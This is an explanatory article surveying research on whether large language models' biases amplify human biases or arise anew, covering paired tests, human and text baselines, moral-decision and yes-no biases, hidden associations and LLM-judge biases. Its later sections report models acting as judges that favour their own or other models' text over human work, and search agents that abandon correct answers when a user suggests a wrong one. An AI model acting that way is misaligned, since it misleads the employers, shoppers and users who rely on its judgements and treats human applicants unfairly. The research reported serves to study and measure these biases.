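# Whether the biases of large language models amplify human biases or are new

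## What the question asks and how a bias is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Organisations now use these models to help lend money, review papers, screen job applicants and design products, and researchers have found systematic biases in all of these uses. Some of the biases exaggerate prejudices and errors that people already have, while others have no known human counterpart. Researchers disagree about which kind is more common. The answer matters to developers because removing prejudice from the training text will not fix a bias that didn't come from that text.

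An LLM goes through two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text written mostly by people. *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (Ferrara, 2023) lists web pages, books, social media posts and chat logs among the sources for the models behind ChatGPT. Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample instructions with good answers. Then they collect human ratings of its answers, train a second program to predict those ratings, and adjust the model until the program predicts high ratings for its answers. For some newer models, they also reward correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as arithmetic. The model can pick up biases from the people who wrote its pretraining text, and post-training can add others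 through the raters' preferences, the developer's policies and the side effects of optimizing for a score.

### Bias and the standard behind it

A bias is a systematic change in a judgement caused by something that should not affect it, such as a name, the order of options or a writing style. Random inconsistency does not count as bias. For example, a reviewer might score the same paper 6 on Monday and 7 on Tuesday for no reason.

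The words "should not" imply a standard, which has to be stated. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* treats bias as deviation from a standard, so there are different types of bias for statistical, moral, legal, social and other standards. Suppose a model writes a hundred stories about engineers, 30 of them about women, in a country where women hold 17% of engineering jobs. The model under-represents women relative to an even split but over-represents them relative to the workforce. Researchers have often left their choice of standard unstated. Blodgett, Barocas and Daumé (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found their motivations "often vague, inconsistent, and lacking in normative reasoning".

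A social bias depends on a person's group, such as their race, gender or institution. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement that need not involve social groups. A standard example is anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls their later estimate towards it.

Philosophers disagree about how broadly to define bias. *Bias*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, describes Kelly's account of bias as systematic departure from a norm or standard, and objects that this account is too broad. Someone who always makes the same mistake in long division departs systematically from the rules of arithmetic, yet few people would call that person biased. A definition that requires an irrelevant feature to affect the judgement excludes such mistakes.

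### The paired test

Kelly links many biases to violations of the requirement to "treat like cases alike". A paired test checks for such violations by showing a judge the same case twice, with one irrelevant feature changed, and measuring the difference between the two judgments.

Economists ran such tests on people long before anyone ran them on models. Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* describes a well-known one that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They answered 1,300 job advertisements with close to 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names, which were typical of either European Americans or African Americans. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview.

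Models are easier to test than employers because a model that starts each run afresh has no memory of the other version of a file. A person who sees the same file twice will notice, so experimenters usually have to give the two versions to different people and compare averages. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes a test of this sort in which the changed feature was dialect. Several widely used models were more likely to assign a speaker to a lower-status job, convict the speaker of a crime and pass a death sentence when the same content was in African American English rather than Standard American English. When researchers asked the same systems directly about African Americans, the answers were positive, so direct questions would have missed the bias.

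A paired test detects only uneven treatment. The reviewer of Kelly's book imagines a basketball referee who makes the same wrong call against both teams equally often. That referee would pass a paired test, and so would a model that underrates every loan applicant to the same degree. The changed feature may also suggest more than the experimenter intends, since a first name can indicate age or income as well as race.

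### Comparing the model's gap with the human gap

A paired test on a model shows that the model has a bias. To find out whether the bias is new, the experimenter also needs the human baseline, which is the size of the same bias in people given the same task.

In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 loan files and makes two versions of each, identical in income, debts and repayment history. One version bears a name common in group A and the other a name common in group B. Loan officers approve 70% of the A versions and 65% of the B versions, so the human baseline is a gap of 5 percentage points. A model reads the same files and approves 70% and 58%, a gap of 12 points. The model's bias has the same direction as the officers' and is 2.4 times as large. The model approves the A versions at the same rate as the officers, so the increase comes entirely from group B, which gets 70 fewer approvals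 per 1,000 files than it does from the officers.

The same comparison can be made for a different feature, the wording of a short letter in which each applicant explains what the loan is for. The bank has an LLM reword half of the letters without changing any facts. The officers approve 67% of files with either kind of letter, while the model approves 74% of files with reworded letters and 66% of files with the applicants' own. The officers show no gap here, so the model's 8-point gap is not an enlargement of theirs.

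The table gives these two results along with other outcomes that the bank might have found.

| Feature changed | Officers approve | Model approves | Human gap | Model gap | Name for the model's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name (A, B) | 70%, 65% | 70%, 65% | 5 | 5 | Inherited: same direction, about the same size |
| Name (A, B) | 70%, 65% | 70%, 58% | 5 | 12 | Amplified: same direction, larger |
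| Name (A, B) | 70%, 65% | 70%, 68% | 5 | 2 | Reduced: smaller than in people |
| Name (A, B) | 70%, 65% | 66%, 70% | 5 | −4 | Reversed: points the other way |
| Letter (reworded, own) | 67%, 67% | 74%, 66% | 0 | 8 | New: people show no measurable bias |

The bias in the last row, called AI–AI bias, is a model's preference for things described by a model over the same things described by a person. It is a particular worry with LLM judges, which are models that score, rank or choose between pieces of work, because models now produce much of that work.

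Whether a bias can be measured depends on the size of the experiment. If each decision is independent of the others, 1,000 files in each version give a margin of error of about 4 points either way on the officers' gap, which is small enough to distinguish 5 points from zero. With 200 files in each version, the margin grows to about 9 points. Researchers would then detect the model's 12-point gap but miss the officers' 5-point gap, and would mistake an amplified bias for a new one.

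The choice of scale can also change whether a bias is labelled inherited or reduced. If officers approved 10% of group A and 5% of group B, and a model approved 40% and 35%, both gaps would be 5 percentage points and the bias would look inherited. Measured as a ratio, the bias would be reduced, because the officers approved group A at twice the rate of group B and the model at only 1.14 times the rate.

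### People or text as the baseline

Many studies have no people, such as loan officers, to compare with the model, so they compare it with its training text instead. The choice of baseline can change the answer.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the language model OLMo with its pretraining text, a published collection called Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted how often male and female words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. They then had the base model and two post-trained versions write about the same occupations and counted again. Their score is the average distance from an even split between the sexes, from 0 for an even split to 0.5 when only one sex appears. The training text scored 0.25, an average split of about 75 to 25. The base model scored 0.35, or about 85 to 15, so it amplified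 the bias in its training text.

The two post-trained versions scored 0.21 and 0.25. The second score was identical to the text's, but that version over-represented women in most occupations, whereas the text over-represented men. In healthcare support, where the text was almost evenly split at 0.01, the same version scored 0.37. The score is a distance and has no sign, so it can't be used to distinguish an inherited bias from a reversed one.

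Training text is also a poor measure of what people think or do. In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Thaler and colleagues found that women were less represented in the text than in the same jobs in United States labour statistics. People's choices about what to write had skewed the text before any model learned from it.

Suppose the bank's model in the loan example learned from text in which lenders favour group A over group B by 12 points. The model's own 12-point gap is then amplified relative to the officers' 5-point gap but inherited from the text. The exaggeration was already in the text, and training added nothing to it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that studies typically find effects "exaggerated relative to the training data and the humans who produced it", which combines two comparisons that a study has to make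 separately.

Text can differ from its authors in a less obvious way, because people write about biases as well as showing them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave two LLMs, ChatGPT-4o and Qwen, scientific reports on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The models then showed loss aversion in their own choices, even when the report explicitly called it a bias, and the effect was larger when the report described a larger one. The reports were in the prompt, so the experiment is indirect evidence about pretraining, but it makes it plausible that a model could pick up a bias from authors who were warning against it.

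Some comparisons with people also measure whether errors follow the same pattern, but not whether they are the same size. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models' forecasting errors with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT, finds a correlation of 0.87, and concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. The correlation shows that the two sets of errors rise and fall together, but it would be just as high if the models' errors were all twice as large. The result is therefore good evidence of a shared pattern, but it doesn't show whether the bias is inherited or amplified.

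### Where a bias comes from

The labels in the table compare the sizes and directions of biases, while an older scheme sorts biases by origin. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three categories. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises them, pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. A program that lists job applicants alphabetically has a technical bias, because it favours people whose names come early in the alphabet. A program has an emergent bias if it worked well for the people it was built for but works badly for a later group of users.

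The two schemes overlap only in part. An inherited bias is usually pre-existing, and many new biases are technical. An amplified bias is typically a mixture, a pre-existing bias that something in training has enlarged, and separating the parts requires tracing the bias to a stage of training. The meaning of "emergent" has also changed since 1996. Ferrara uses "emergence" for unexpected biases that arise from the interaction between a model's parameters and its data, which Friedman and Nissenbaum would more likely have classified as technical.

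The classic evidence that pre-existing bias passes into machines through text alone predates modern LLMs. It comes from a 2017 paper by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which builds on the Implicit Association Test. In that test, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. They are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed, and psychologists use the difference in speed to measure the strength of the association.

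Caliskan and colleagues built an equivalent test for word statistics. They used GloVe, a program that had processed 840 billion words of web text and represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, a vector, such that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. For any word w, such as "rose", they took its average similarity to a set of pleasant words A and subtracted its average similarity to a set of unpleasant words B:

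s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The effect size is the average s of the flower words minus the average s of the insect words, divided by the standard deviation of s across all the flower and insect words.

Every association they tested ran in the same direction as in people. The word vectors associated flowers with pleasantness more than insects, with an effect size of 1.50 against 1.35 in people. They also associated European American names with pleasantness more than African American names, at 1.41 against 1.17, and male names with career words and female names with family words, at 1.81 against 0.72. The vectors reflected facts too. How strongly an occupation word was associated with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. On the CITP Blog, in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan had already pointed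 out that an algorithm has no good way to distinguish between prejudices, facts and harmless associations.

The difference between 1.81 for the vectors and 0.72 for people does not show amplification, because the human figure is divided by variation in people's response times and the vector figure by variation between words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the work, compares the vector test to measuring the average association over everyone who wrote the text, with no way to observe how those writers differ. The work establishes that a machine can acquire human associations from text alone, but not whether those associations become stronger or weaker than they were in people. It also tested GloVe, which had no post-training and made no decisions about anyone.

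### Three views

One view is that LLMs pick up human biases and amplify them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue for this view and add that many of the biases grow from one generation of models to the next.

The view that models create biases holds that some biases arise when a model is built or used and are not copied from people. The same three psychologists accept that this also happens. They cite AI–AI bias, and experiments in which models came to favour some invented social groups over others, although no prejudice about those groups could have existed beforehand.

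One view is that post-training reduces or reverses human biases. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3, a later model in the OLMo family, to write about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. The model made more of these workers women than United States labour statistics would predict, except in the most male-dominated occupations. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the first step of post-training and 3.14 times after the last. They compared the results with the workforce, but nobody asked people to write the same stories, so there is still no human baseline for this bias.

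## The view that models amplify human bias

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that models exaggerate the biases of the people whose text they were trained on, that fair-sounding answers hide these biases, and that the exaggeration grows with each generation of models. They reject the common view that a model only mirrors its training data and that developers therefore need cleaner data.

The evidence they cite goes well beyond race and gender. Models select candidates by falsely inferring trustworthiness and competence from the shape of a face. They also repeat reasoning errors known from psychology experiments, often in a more extreme form than people do. To explain why such biases stay hidden, the three researchers compare models to people who hold egalitarian views but still act on old associations. They argue that post-training teaches a model to give the unbiased answer to a direct question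 but leaves the association in place, so it still affects decisions. The people whose ratings guide post-training may also pass on their own hidden biases.

Their article is a short commentary, so its argument depends on the experiments it cites. Steven Lehr, a co-author, owns equity in a company that works on removing bias from models.

### How a learner can exaggerate a pattern

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple reason why a program trained to fit biased data would exaggerate the bias. A classifier trained only for accuracy on unbalanced data learns to always predict the majority label, because mistakes on the minority barely lower its accuracy.

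Suppose 70% of the examples of a job show men, and a system must predict a worker's sex from the job alone. If it predicts "man" 70% of the time and "woman" 30% of the time, it will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. If it predicts "man" every time, it will be right in 70%. Training for accuracy therefore favors predicting "man" every time, so men make up 70% of the examples but 100% of the predictions.

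Further information changes the guess only if it outweighs what the job suggests. Suppose the system also sees a blurred photograph of a kind twice as common for women as for men. The job alone gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of a man, and the photograph halves them to 7 to 6, so "man" is still the best guess. The photograph would have to favour a woman by more than 7 to 3 to change the answer.

An LLM works differently in pretraining. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it scores best on average when those probabilities match the frequencies in the text, here 70% and 30%. The exaggeration can come later, when the model has to pick a word. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours the likelier words. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the chance of picking the first is

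p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If a model gives "man" a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative 0.3, it writes "man" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 84% of the time at 0.5 and almost always near 0. Post-training can have the same effect at any temperature. If a developer rewards the model for each correct answer, always giving the more likely answer brings the most reward. A model can therefore learn the frequencies in its training text exactly and still give the more common answer more often than the text does.

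### Amplification relative to training data

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect in image-recognition systems, five years before the release of ChatGPT. One system learned to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it, from a collection covering 212 activities. Their bias score for an activity is the share of its photographs that show one sex, counting only photographs of a man or a woman. For cooking, the score towards women was 0.66 in the training photographs. In the labels that the system gave to new photographs, it was 0.84. They averaged this increase over all n activities, scoring each towards the sex that was already in the majority:

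mean amplification = (1/n) Σ (score in the system's labels − score in the training data)

The result was 0.050, or 5 percentage points, overall and 0.072, or 7.2 points, for activities in which one sex had made up more than 70% of the training photographs. Some changes were much larger. For example, men were 40% of the people serving food or drink in the training data but 12% in the system's labels. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, and in the rest the bias stayed the same or shrank.

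The measure assumes that the new cases resemble the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated what happens when the two differ. They asked Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions, for pictures of people in 62 occupations. They compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in training images whose captions named the same occupation. On average, the generated images were 12.6 percentage points further from an even split than the training images were.

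The captions, however, differed from the prompts, which never mentioned a worker's sex. People who write captions mention it more often when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the female mechanics had captions that mentioned their sex, compared with only 30% of the male ones. Women made up 25% of all the engineers in the training images, but only 10% of those whose captions contained no gender words and 10% of the engineers the program generated. When Seshadri and colleagues dropped the captions with gender words, average amplification fell to 8.7 points. When they also kept only the captions that most resembled the prompts, it fell to 4.4. About two thirds of the apparent amplification had come from differences between the captions and the prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, very little amplification remained.

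The same problem may affect Thaler and colleagues' comparison of OLMo with its training text, because they counted sentences that contained both an occupation and a male or female word. If writers mention a worker's sex mainly when it is unusual, those sentences will look more balanced than the associations the model learned.

Even a perfect comparison with training data would not supply a human baseline.

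### Moral decisions compared with people's

The best evidence for the amplification view concerns omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In a medical example from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), an adviser with this bias would let a scheduled operation go ahead, but would not arrange the same operation for the same patient if it were unscheduled. The evidence comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, in which Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same moral problems in three studies and looked for the cause of the differences in a fourth.

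In the first study, 285 people from a representative United States sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) worked through 22 problems. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, in which weighing costs and benefits conflicted with following a moral rule. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models showed this preference whether or not acting meant breaking the rule, so respect for rules can't explain it.

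The other nine problems set self-interest against the common good, such as deciding whether to save water in a drought. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act, while the models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Cheung and colleagues describe the models as more altruistic than people, but nearly all of the difference came from problems where the altruistic choice was to do nothing. Because people showed almost no such preference for inaction in these nine problems, it is a new bias here, although it was an amplified one in the 13 dilemmas.

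The second study, with 474 people, separated a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". One question is not enough to tell them apart, as shown by an example from 404 Media in which someone is on an important call when their roommate needs help.

| Question | Answer from a model that prefers inaction | Answer from a model that prefers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you leave the call to help? | No (stays on the call) | No (stays on the call) |
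| Do you stay on the call rather than help? | Yes (stays on the call) | No (leaves the call) |

The models again preferred inaction more than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, whereas people's answers stayed fairly stable.

For the third study, with 491 people, Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. They asked about each behaviour and about its opposite. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the "yes" and "no" versions, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Cheung and colleagues say this yes–no bias has not been found in people, which would make it new. If the 4.6-point difference reflects a real human tendency in the same direction, the models' bias is an amplified form of it, about two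 to seven times as large. Dolan writes that people showed neither the yes–no bias nor a preference for inaction in these everyday cases, which would make the models' preference for inaction new here too.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1, which were the base model, the chatbot version, and Centaur, a version further trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, so Cheung and colleagues conclude that both probably arise when developers fine-tune a model for chat.

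This result fits poorly with the amplification view. If Llama had learned a preference for inaction from human text and then exaggerated it, the base model should have shown a preference at least as strong as the human one. The bias is in the same direction as the human bias but seems to have arisen later in training. Raters who liked cautious answers could have caused it, and so could a developer's policy of avoiding harm. Comparing the three versions can't distinguish between these causes, and it covers only one family of models.

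### The pull towards "no"

People in surveys tend to agree with whatever a question states, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of this bias and tests five models for it. Braun asked questions about legal texts in a neutral form that offered two labels, such as "valid" or "void", and again as yes/no questions, such as "Is this clause valid?" In English, all five models shifted towards "no" in the yes/no form. GPT-4o chose the second label for 37% of the neutral questions and answered "no" to 63% of the yes/no versions. There was no clear pattern in German and Polish.

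Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means. The counts for another wording, "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", suggest a different explanation. Here "no" means "valid", so a pull towards "no" should have produced more answers that meant "valid", but all five models gave fewer. For GPT-4o the number fell from 2,129 to 1,476 out of about 3,400. Under either wording, the models rejected the statement in the question more often, whereas people tend to accept it. Braun tested no people on these questions, so the human comparison comes from other surveys.

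Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, distinguished between such explanations in ten newer models, using 20 moral dilemmas drawn partly from Cheung and colleagues. An answer of "no" combines the word itself, a negative verdict and a position in the list of options. Huang varied the wording of the question and the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels to isolate the verdict. The scale for the results runs from −1, the strongest possible pull towards "no", to 1, the strongest possible pull in the opposite direction.

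Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall pull of −0.91. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21, and the model had almost no preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, looked nearly unbiased at −0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Reasoning before answering reduced Sonnet's overall pull by 0.70, but some of the biases remained in other models.

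Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted which biases it had, which counts against the claim that biases grow with each generation. Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and used other models to classify these answers. The classified decisions agreed closely with the original models' numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). Much of the yes–no bias therefore comes from forcing models to answer in a fixed format.

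A tendency to answer "no" also complicates the measurement of omission bias. Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. The first question asks whether to have the friend do it, and the second asks whether to stop the friend, who will otherwise go ahead. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first case and lets it die quickly in the second, so Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. The rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, and it was lower in the larger model of each family. But "no" means inaction in both questions, so a model that just tends to say "no" gets the same score as one that avoids acting.

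The choice of scenarios also raised the rate. Lee and colleagues kept the scenarios in which a model gave conflicting answers when told to reason from different moral philosophies. The average rate was about 30% in these scenarios and 17% in a random sample of the full set. Lee and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions.

### Bias hidden behind fair answers

In the dialect experiments, published in Nature in 2024, Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King found that models judged speakers of African American English more harshly. Marin-Llobet and colleagues add that the stereotypes behind these judgements were more negative than anything people now willingly say. They also report that post-training reduces overt bias but not this covert kind.

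The contrast between a model's direct answers and its decisions is good evidence that the bias is hidden. The comparison with people is weaker evidence, because it compares the models' covert judgements with people's open statements, and people's covert judgements may also be harsher than what they say. A human baseline would require people to read the same passages and choose the jobs, verdicts and sentences.

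Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, looked for hidden bias across a wider range of groups. They began with GPT-4, which looked nearly unbiased on standard tests. When a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer it, GPT-4's response correctly indicated this 98% of the time. They then gave eight models a written task based on the Implicit Association Test. Each model received a list of words and had to write one of two group names, such as "black" or "white", next to each word.

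Bai and colleagues score a response by adding the share of the words paired with "white" that are pleasant to the share of the words paired with "black" that are unpleasant, then subtracting 1. A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. In one response, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which scores 1. In another, five of the seven school subjects it paired with "girl" were humanities and five of the seven it paired with "boy" were sciences, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. The associations, averaged over the eight models, were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

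In a second task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommended who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. Biases in such decisions were weaker than in the word lists, but the two were related. In GPT-4, a one-unit rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time instead of a pair. They suggest that post-training may partly explain this difference, since it relies on raters who compare answers and may strengthen biases in comparisons.

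None of this shows amplification. Bai and colleagues say that people do not associate "black" with negative words as uniformly as GPT-4 did, but they warn against comparing their scores with human scores on the Implicit Association Test, which measures reaction times. Their task may produce extreme scores because the model has to write one name or the other for each word. Even a slight preference can come out as eight words out of eight, just as a 70% majority can become 100%. People given the same task might also produce extreme scores.

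Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues, among others, for their claim that bias grows with each generation. However, Bai and colleagues compared models by size rather than by generation. Larger models had stronger word associations, but the bias in their decisions seemed unrelated to size.

### Anchoring and sunk cost in search agents

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten recent models as agents that ran their own searches and chose which documents to read. The questions were about invented people and events, so the agents couldn't answer from memory.

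To test anchoring, Xiao and Yu gave the agent a first page of search results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. They swapped the order of the first two and counted how often the agent adopted the wrong answer. The agent could search or open documents only three times in total before answering. This is a looser sense of anchoring than the usual one, which concerns numbers.

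The sunk-cost test was based on people's tendency to persist with a failing course because they have already invested in it. Xiao and Yu gave each agent a record of ten earlier steps that led to a dead end, then measured how often it switched to a more productive line of search. For comparison, they used an equally long record of irrelevant steps. The table gives both effects for five of the models.

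| Model | Increase in wrong answers when the wrong document comes first (points) | Drop in switching after a dead end (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 |

A model with a large effect in one test could have none in the other, so the results are not evidence of a single human-like weakness. The causes of the order effect also differed between models. Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which the wrong document came first and it opened the right one. When it did not open the right document, it adopted the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document. When Xiao and Yu gave the models all the evidence in full, so that they did not need to search, they detected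 no order effect in nine of the ten models.

People persist with a losing course partly because they are personally responsible for having chosen it. Xiao and Yu tested for this in agents by telling them either that the earlier work was their own or that a previous assistant had done it. They detected no difference in any model. The agents' behaviour resembles the sunk-cost effect, but it may have a different cause.

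In a third test, the user suggested a wrong answer, writing "I believe the answer is" and a name, and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points in GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 in GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not detectably fall in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Xiao and Yu call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but acknowledge that it could equally be trust in the user.

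None of these tests included people. A person with only three chances to search or read might rely just as heavily on the first result, so the tests do not yet show that any of these effects is stronger in models than in humans.

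## The view that models create biases of their own

A model can amplify only a bias that humans already have, and some model biases have no obvious human counterpart. Researchers who stress these cases attribute them to training, automated judging and the pursuit of a goal. The yes–no bias, which probably arises in fine-tuning for chat, may be one example.

Models can even infer a preference from reports of human behaviour when the people described had no such preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih studied social proof, the tendency to treat other people's choices as a sign of what is good. They gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of behaviour that clearly revealed nothing about what people liked, just as eating the only meal on a flight reveals nothing about a passenger's tastes. The models still showed social proof biases.

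### Order, length and other surface features

Developers often use LLM judges to compare two answers to the same question, because human evaluation is slow and expensive. A judge has a position bias if it tends to choose an answer because it appears first or second. To measure this, experimenters show the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders. A judge that considers only content will choose the same answer both times.

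In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) measured position bias in models choosing between two descriptions of the same product. An unbiased model would choose the first description half the time. GPT-4 chose it 75% of the time and Llama-3-70b 83%, but Qwen1.5-72B only 45%. The bias also changed with the task. Llama-3-8b chose the first product description 63% of the time, but the first of two paper abstracts only 17%.

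Position bias can distort the measurement of every other preference, which is another reason to show both orders. Laurito and colleagues imagine a judge that picks the first item in 80% of cases whatever it contains. In the other 20%, the judge goes by content and picks the text written by a model nine times out of ten. The results then depend heavily on the order:

- With the model's text first, the judge picks it in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98% of cases.
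- With the model's text second, the judge picks it in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of cases.
- Over both orders, the average is 58%.

An experimenter who used only one order would report an overwhelming preference either for or against the model's text. Averaging the two orders gives the right direction, but a figure much closer to 50% than the judge's real preference of 90%. In this simple case, the experimenter can still recover the real figure. Position decided 98% − 18% = 80% of the choices, and in the remaining 20%, the judge chose the model's text 18/20 = 90% of the time. Laurito and colleagues averaged the two orders without this correction, so their figures for GPT-4 and Llama-3-70b probably understate how much those models prefer one kind of text.

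Length and formatting need a different test, because the experimenter has to change the answers themselves. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, start with questions that have one right and one wrong answer. A second model rewrites the wrong answer so that it has some attractive feature, such as greater length, while trying to keep it wrong. The judge then chooses between the right answer and the rewritten one. The effect of the feature is

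error rate with rewritten wrong answers − error rate with original wrong answers

Lai and colleagues also used this test to search for biases that nobody had listed. They started with seven known biases and prompted the judge to explain its mistakes, then to explain those explanations. From this text, the second model generated candidate biases, which they tested in the same way. Among the biases they found were a preference for unusual information over familiar information and a preference for answers that repeat the source text exactly, even when other answers are just as good.

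Rewriting the wrong answers raised the error rates of seven small open models, used as judges, by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, which is worse than chance. The largest average increase, 11.1 points, was in mathematics, where the judges had made the fewest mistakes before the rewriting.

Lai and colleagues found fewer biases in stronger models and conclude that bias affects those models less. In the Qwen2.5 family, they found 48 biases in the smallest model, 27 in the middle one and 19 in the largest. But the largest model's error rate rose by 10.1 points, while the smallest model's rose by 4.5. The smallest was already wrong almost half the time, so it had little room to get worse. Lai and colleagues also counted a bias as real if it raised the error rate by any amount, so some of the 48 may be noise.

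Much stronger judges are still vulnerable. Lai and colleagues used their method to build a harder set of questions, JudgeBench-Pro, and tested five powerful models on it. Four did no better than random guessing. The questions were meant to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how often these judges make mistakes in ordinary use.

It is less certain that these biases are new. The order and length of answers can sway people too, and a model could have learned to favor long answers from raters who preferred them during post-training. Lai and colleagues did not give people the rewritten answers, so any bias they found could be inherited, amplified or new.

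### Preference for a model's own text

A judge has a self-preference if it favours its own text. Self-preference is harder to measure than position bias because the judge's text might be better. The experimenter has to hold quality constant while comparing the judge's text with text by people and other models.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, tests whether LLMs favor résumés they wrote, because applicants now use LLMs to polish their résumés and employers use LLMs to screen them. Models consistently preferred their own résumés to those written by people or by other models, even when the content was equally good. The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across major commercial and open models, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). An applicant may therefore gain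 from using the same model as the employer.

One possible explanation is that a model recognises its own writing. Laurito and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues as evidence that models have some ability to do this. But a model could also favour a familiar style without identifying the author, and many models may share that style.

The product experiment by Laurito and colleagues supports the second explanation, at least for advertisements. GPT-3.5 chose its own advertisements over human ones 74% of the time and GPT-4's over human ones 89% of the time. Models from other companies also preferred GPT-4's advertisements to human ones. If GPT-3.5 had mainly been favouring its own writing, its advertisements should have done better than GPT-4's. In the résumé experiment, by contrast, models did favour their own text over other models' text, so both preferences probably exist.

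### Products and papers

Laurito and colleagues tested for AI–AI bias, which is broader than self-preference. They adapted the paired test that economists had run on job applications, varying who wrote the description rather than the applicant's name.

For the first part, they collected 109 products from an online shop. GPT-4 reduced each human-written advertisement to a list of features, without the sales language, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then wrote a new advertisement from the list. A model acting as a shopper's assistant saw both advertisements and had to recommend the product from one of them. Since both described the same product, the choice could only depend on the writing.

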